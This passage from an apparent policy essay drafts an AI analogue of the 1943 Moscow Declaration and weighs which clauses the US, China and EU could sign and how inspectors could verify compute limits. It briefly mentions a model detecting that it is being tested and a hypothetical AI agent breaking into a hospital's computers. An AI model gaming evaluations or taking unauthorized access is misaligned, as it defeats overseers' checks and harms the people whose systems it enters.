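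The example changes if both states can stop, which is worth 0 to each. If D is 100, a state that races alone while its rival stops can expect 80, so it has a strong reason to cheat. If D is 1,000, racing alone is worth −10, and the state would rather stop as long as it is sure that its rival has stopped too. An accident that made both governments believe the higher figure would not end the race by itself, but it would remove this reason to cheat. Each state would still need to trust that the other had stopped, and inspections can help with that. An agreement drafted before the accident would then be much more useful than one diplomats had yet to begin.

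Governments also interpret accidents differently. They disagreed after Hiroshima too, as the failed talks of 1946 showed, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument that contrasts a "unified response" then with the lack of agreement about AI. After an AI disaster in one country, its rival might conclude that the technology was dangerous or simply that the other country's engineers were careless. It could easily decide to blame the engineers, since each country already blames the other, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

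### Fear of one another

States may cooperate because they fear each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missiles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this could happen with AI. In its scenario, an American company develops a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. Fearing that the Americans will use the system to reach superintelligence, China threatens war. To avoid a nuclear conflict, the United States lets China verify that American development has slowed, and China may receive a share of the economic benefits. Most of the inspections take place in the United States because most of the chips are there.

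This reverses the 1946 American plan, which would have sent surveyors into the Soviet Union first. It would also be a frightening way to reach an agreement. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a computer program that many officials still regard as science fiction. But they think either might risk war if its rival were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

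The same fear can speed up a race. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each government may overestimate the other's progress. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence now, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start. Even if fear produced an agreement, it would probably be between two governments. Other countries would have no more say than they had in the Cold War missile talks.

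### Companies hold the technology

In 1943 the four governments commanded the armies that would enforce the peace, although private factories made many of the weapons. Today companies decide which frontier models to build, how fast to build them and when to release them. Chesterman gives the Global Digital Compact of 2024 as an example of how this affects international agreements. In it, UN member states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

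An agreement is still possible when private companies own the technology. Companies also made CFCs, and governments could order them to stop. The US government can restrict exports of chips and has already forced Anthropic to withdraw models. But whether a government uses such powers depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the files of certain advanced models, but its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A government that signed an AI treaty might be able to control its companies but choose not to.

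AI companies are also much more important to their countries' economies than CFC manufacturers were. Chesterman argues that large parts of the economy now depend on their success, which makes governments reluctant to stop them. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry. But some of these companies now ask for limits, and they have the information an institution would need. An AI charter would therefore have to bind governments to control companies, and probably give companies some formal duties, whereas the drafters of 1945 could leave companies out.

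### No victory and little time

The signatories of 1943 did not know when victory would come, but they expected everyone to recognise it, and the new organisation would then become necessary. Germany and Japan would be in no position to object to the terms. AI has no such clear moment. In MIRI's comparison, victory would mean that researchers had solved the problem of controlling superintelligence. The draft agreement suggests that governments could lift the restrictions after a research field had built up years of success and experts agreed that its methods worked. Companies waiting to resume training would declare these conditions met long before cautious governments did.

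Capabilities may also change faster than diplomats can write a charter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their limit of 16 H100 chips would therefore have to fall to fewer than two after two years, roughly the time between the Four Nations Declaration and the Charter's entry into force. After nine years, the time governments spent negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention, the limit would have to be below the power of a modern laptop. The trend may not continue that long, but sudden advances could also speed it up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of progress by itself.

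A ban on research is meant to slow this decline, but it would begin only once the treaty was in force. The earlier MIRI draft addresses the problem another way, by making the limits easy to change. If delay posed a security risk, the agency's director-general could lower a limit immediately for up to 30 days. Keeping the lower limit would require the council's approval, and if members could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority would decide. Permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any amendment to the UN Charter, so accepting this procedure would be a far larger concession than any of them made in 1945. An American president would have to let an international official tighten the rules for American companies immediately, and then accept a vote that the United States could lose.

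## Which principles could governments sign now? A test clause by clause

A government that would never accept such a procedure might still sign a page of principles, as the four powers did in 1943. The illustrative text below adapts five of their seven clauses to AI. No government has proposed it.

1. Joint work (from clause 1): the signatories will continue their joint work to keep frontier AI under human control.
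2. Institution (from clause 4): they recognise the necessity of establishing, at the earliest practicable date, an international institution for frontier AI, based on the sovereign equality of states and open to all of them.
3. Consultation (from clause 5): until that institution exists, they will promptly tell one another about serious AI incidents, and will consult one another and any other affected state with a view to joint action.
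4. Restraint (from clause 6): they will not attack, sabotage or break into another state's AI laboratories or data centres, except for the purposes of this declaration and after joint consultation.
5. Limits (from clause 7): they will work with one another and with other states towards a practicable and verifiable agreement on limits to frontier AI.

The two clauses missing from the AI text dealt with the enemy's surrender and the terms imposed on it. They gave the signatories an immediate joint task and put the burden of disarming on Germany and Japan. Without them, every limit in the AI text applies to the signatories. The nearest substitute would be a promise to stop terrorists and criminals from using AI to make biological weapons, which almost any government could sign. But that promise would cover only misuse. According to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September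 about three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

### Who could sign each clause

These judgements rest on what governments had said publicly by early December 2026.

| Clause | United States | China | European Union | Call's signatories | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only careful wording |
| Institution | No | Probably, within the UN | Probably | Probably | A change of American policy |
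| Consultation | Yes with China, uncertain with others | Yes with the United States, uncertain with others | Yes | Yes | Only careful wording |
| Restraint | A narrow version at most | A narrow version at most | Probably | Probably | A change of policy in both powers |
| Limits | No | Unclear | Perhaps | Perhaps | Changes of policy, and technical means that do not yet exist |

The European Union's position is the hardest to determine. The president of the European Commission signed the Call for Control, but all 27 governments must normally agree to a formal EU statement on foreign policy, and only eight had signed the Call when it launched. France was not among the eight, but Shang and Tan reported that its foreign minister urged the Security Council in September to agree on common rules and a global governance mechanism within the UN.

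**Joint work.** The phrase "human control" has the widest support. The Call's signatories wrote that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control". Xi used similar words at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The American position is narrower. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) attributes its account of the November agreement to Bessent, who was speaking only about military decisions.

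To win American support, drafters would have to leave out the words "regulation" and "governance" and mention growth. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly he would not "stifle growth", but also that the United States would lead safely and responsibly. His administration does not object to declarations as such. In June Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity, and IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him saying that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity". The other signatories would give up nothing by adding a sentence about AI's benefits, since the Call has one too.

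The technology's name could cause more trouble. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the declaration used that term without defining it, a government could argue that its promises did not apply to any existing model.

The United States would refuse the **institution** clause today. Trump again rejected global regulation of AI in November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). American officials might accept a "standing arrangement for sharing incident reports", but signing those words would not mean agreeing that an institution should exist. Any wording weak enough for the United States to accept would therefore remove the agreement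 in principle.

China could probably sign if the clause placed the institution within the UN, though that would make American agreement even less likely. If the clause did not say which institution it meant, China could claim that WAICO already fulfilled it. Requiring the institution to be able to "enable verification", as the Call does, would prevent this, but China might then refuse to sign. The Call's signatories would have to go from exploring an institution to recognising that one is necessary. Most of them probably could, though none has yet had to decide whether to do so.

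**Consultation.** The United States and China have already agreed on a channel for incidents. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September. The Call's signatories asked for shared reporting of serious incidents. The governments and companies that met in Paris went further, agreeing on "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting and verification (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

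The United States would not sign a clause that opens with "until that institution exists", because it rejects the institution. "Until they agree on other arrangements" would work just as well. The promise to consult any affected state is more valuable and harder to get, since the September channel covers only the two powers. In exchange for that promise, drafters could give up "with a view to joint action", which commits nobody to much.

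**Restraint.** The UN Charter already forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so a promise not to bomb data centres would add little. A promise against sabotage and hacking would add more, but American and Chinese intelligence agencies would resist it. The two governments made a related promise in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

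This clause could also hinder a stricter treaty. The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against AI projects in countries outside the treaty. It also lists cyber and signals intelligence as ways to check compliance, and a ban on breaking into laboratories' networks would remove one of them. Governments might be able to sign a narrower promise now, not to damage or disable another country's civilian data centres in peacetime, which would not restrict spying. This would reassure a leading state considering a pause, because such a state would fear, among other things, sabotage by its rivals.

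**Limits.** The United States would refuse even a promise as weak as the one made in 1943, when the four powers agreed only to confer and cooperate towards an agreement on armaments. It has told the Security Council that worries about control are no reason to constrain AI's development. China has not said which limits it would accept, and a limit that froze the present ranking would leave it in second place. The Call's signatories asked for a meeting when models cross a capability threshold, but not for limits. The EU comes closest in its own law. Its AI Act requires developers to assess risks and report incidents for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but still lets them build such models (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

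The word "verifiable" would win over governments that do not trust their rivals. It also makes this the only clause that depends on technology.

### What inspectors could check

Martin and Kelly, both lawyers, argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Ansari, a computer scientist, is more doubtful. He rated the readiness of 20 hardware-based methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He also found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures for how much computation the developers used, and had no independent technical way to confirm those figures. Auditing a rival state that wants to cheat is much harder than auditing a company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator.

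| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of large computing sites | Where the big data centres are | Small sites, and larger ones that a state hides | Usable now |
| Tracking of chips | Where new chips go after they leave the factory | Chips sold earlier, and what owners do with them | Registers and remote checks could start soon |
| Inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether they are switched on | Undeclared sites, and most of what the chips are computing | Counting is possible now, reliable metering is years away |
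| Evaluation of models | What a model does in tests | Models that nobody submits, and abilities that the testers fail to bring out | Usable now if developers cooperate |

**Reporting of sites.** Governments would declare their large data centres, and other states would look for undeclared ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can recognise a data centre of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws roughly 10 megawatts, because it needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for the building. In one test, an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

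Those results assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tries to hide chips, outsiders cannot rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, though the upper end would be hard to hide. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

How much this matters depends on the limit governments choose. Four of the proposals in that comparison would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion calculations a second. If a secret site's chips ran at 40% of that speed, the site would reach each limit in roughly the following times.

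| Limit, in calculations | Secret site with 10,000 chips | Secret site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 10 months |

With present verification methods, other states could be fairly confident that nobody was secretly breaking a limit of 10²⁷, since a long run at a very large site would be hard to hide. They could not be confident about a limit of 10²⁴. But a high limit offers less protection, and governments would have to keep lowering it because better AI methods reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

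**Tracking of chips.** New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes tracking technically feasible today. For existing chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million, enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips.

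Governments could practise verification on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes auditors directing a live video tour of a data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. It suggests that such checks could later help verify an international agreement. The United States does not need an agreement to make these checks a condition of selling chips abroad, but they would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

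**Inspection.** Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips, but telling what the chips are doing is harder. Ansari reports that, with cooperative operators, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who disguises the work. Belfield describes a different check, in which an auditor sends a calculation to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip is busy with an undeclared run, its answer arrives late, and the auditor learns nothing else about the owner's work.

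A meter built into each chip would be more reliable, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If the firms began now, a treaty could start relying on these meters sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a limit, because inspectors need only confirm that the power is off, but it is also the arrangement governments are least likely to accept. Limits on research methods would be harder still to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan everything users ask AI systems, and everything the systems answer, for banned research. Few governments would let foreigners do that, and it would work only on chips the inspectors already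 knew about.

**Evaluating models** tests what they can do, so it can catch a dangerous model that needed little computation. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, by agreement with their developers. Foreign evaluators would need to be sure they had received the real model, and a good score would prove little if the model could detect that it was being tested. Evaluation cannot replace the search for hidden sites, because evaluators cannot test a model that its developer keeps secret.

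Governments therefore could not enforce a low limit today, but they could promise to develop the means to do so. The last clause might instead commit them to "test methods of verification together, and publish the results within a year". China and the Call's signatories could probably accept this. The United States might too, because it already wants better ways of finding smuggled chips.

### Who would have to sign first?

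The 1943 declaration carried weight because its signatories could create the organisation themselves. The closest equivalent for AI would be a text signed by the United States and China, and only such a text could lead to limits on the leading developers. Given their current positions, the two governments could agree on joint work, consultation and perhaps a narrow promise of restraint. They would leave out any commitment to an international body, and other countries would have no part in the arrangement.

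Dozens of countries could sign every clause of an open declaration, but the resulting institution would have no access to the most capable models. It could still collect incident reports and write tests.

A small group that included both powers would be better than either. It would need the EU and the countries that supply the chip industry, above all the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Taiwan is the most awkward case, since TSMC is based there but China would not sign a declaration alongside Taiwan's government. Hull persuaded others to give China a place in 1943, but similar persuasion is unlikely to work on Beijing over Taiwan. TSMC would therefore have to take part in chip tracking through a separate arrangement, perhaps with its customers.

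This small group cannot form around the institution clause while American policy stays as it is. Governments would do better to start with two texts. The United States and China would put their promise to consult into a joint written statement. The Call's signatories, with France, Britain and Japan if they were willing, would sign a second text recognising that an institution is necessary and begin to design it. Both groups should use the same definition of an incident so that they can later combine their reports. The wider group should also leave places for the two powers, as the seabed authority's members did for the United States. Stanciuc reports that Bessent took part in the Paris discussions in November, so the American government is at least willing to listen, even though it did not sign.

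Having two texts might let both powers put off joining indefinitely, but if the other governments wait for them to join, each power gets a veto over whether the institution exists. The four signatories of 1943 never had to give anyone outside their group such a veto.

### How vague can the text be?

The ministers in 1943 could agree on clause 4 quickly because it left out the voting rules, and an AI declaration would need to leave them out too. If its drafters had to decide now whether China and the United States could block an inspection, nobody would sign.

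Vagueness about what the signatories must do is more dangerous than that kind of vagueness about the institution's form, because it lets governments claim progress while doing nothing. Drafters could test each clause by asking whether a government that had been idle for a year could truthfully say it had kept its promise. It could under the joint work clause, because "human control" has no agreed meaning, and under the limits clause, because it could say it was still conferring. It could not under the consultation clause, provided that an incident had happened and everyone knew what counted as one.

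The definition of an incident is therefore the one part that the drafters should make exact. The leaders who signed the Call described AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The clause could start from that wording and require governments to report an incident within, say, three days of discovery. Some governments would refuse to sign terms this demanding, but an agreement would still be worth more with a few signatories that report incidents than with many that don't.

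### Signs that a declaration has force

Outsiders could judge such a declaration by what followed it in the first year.

| Sign | What to look for | After the 1943 declaration | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating mandate | Named officials with instructions to draft a charter | Each government appointed a drafting committee | Guterres has asked for talks on a framework, but not for a charter |
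| Date | A fixed day for a draft or a conference | None in the text | Guterres's request for a framework within a year |
| Secretariat | Staff and a budget | None at first | None in the Call |
| Legislative endorsement | A recorded vote | The US Senate, 85 to 5, six days later | China's legislature has ratified WAICO, and the Call requires no vote |

A mandate is probably the most important of these, because people whose job is to write a charter usually produce one. Governments can start small, as the food conference of 1943 did when it left an interim commission to draft its constitution. An interim commission on AI incidents could begin with a dozen staff and money from the Call's signatories. A vote in a legislature matters most in the United States, where a later president could drop a declaration that only the previous president had supported.

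None of these signs is a guarantee. The Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 had a mandate and reported within its first year, but still failed. The seabed authority's council missed its two-year deadline. A more convincing sign would be a government doing something under the declaration that it would rather have avoided. For example, if an American company's AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in Kenya, and the US government told the Kenyan government before any journalist did, that would show the consultation clause had worked.
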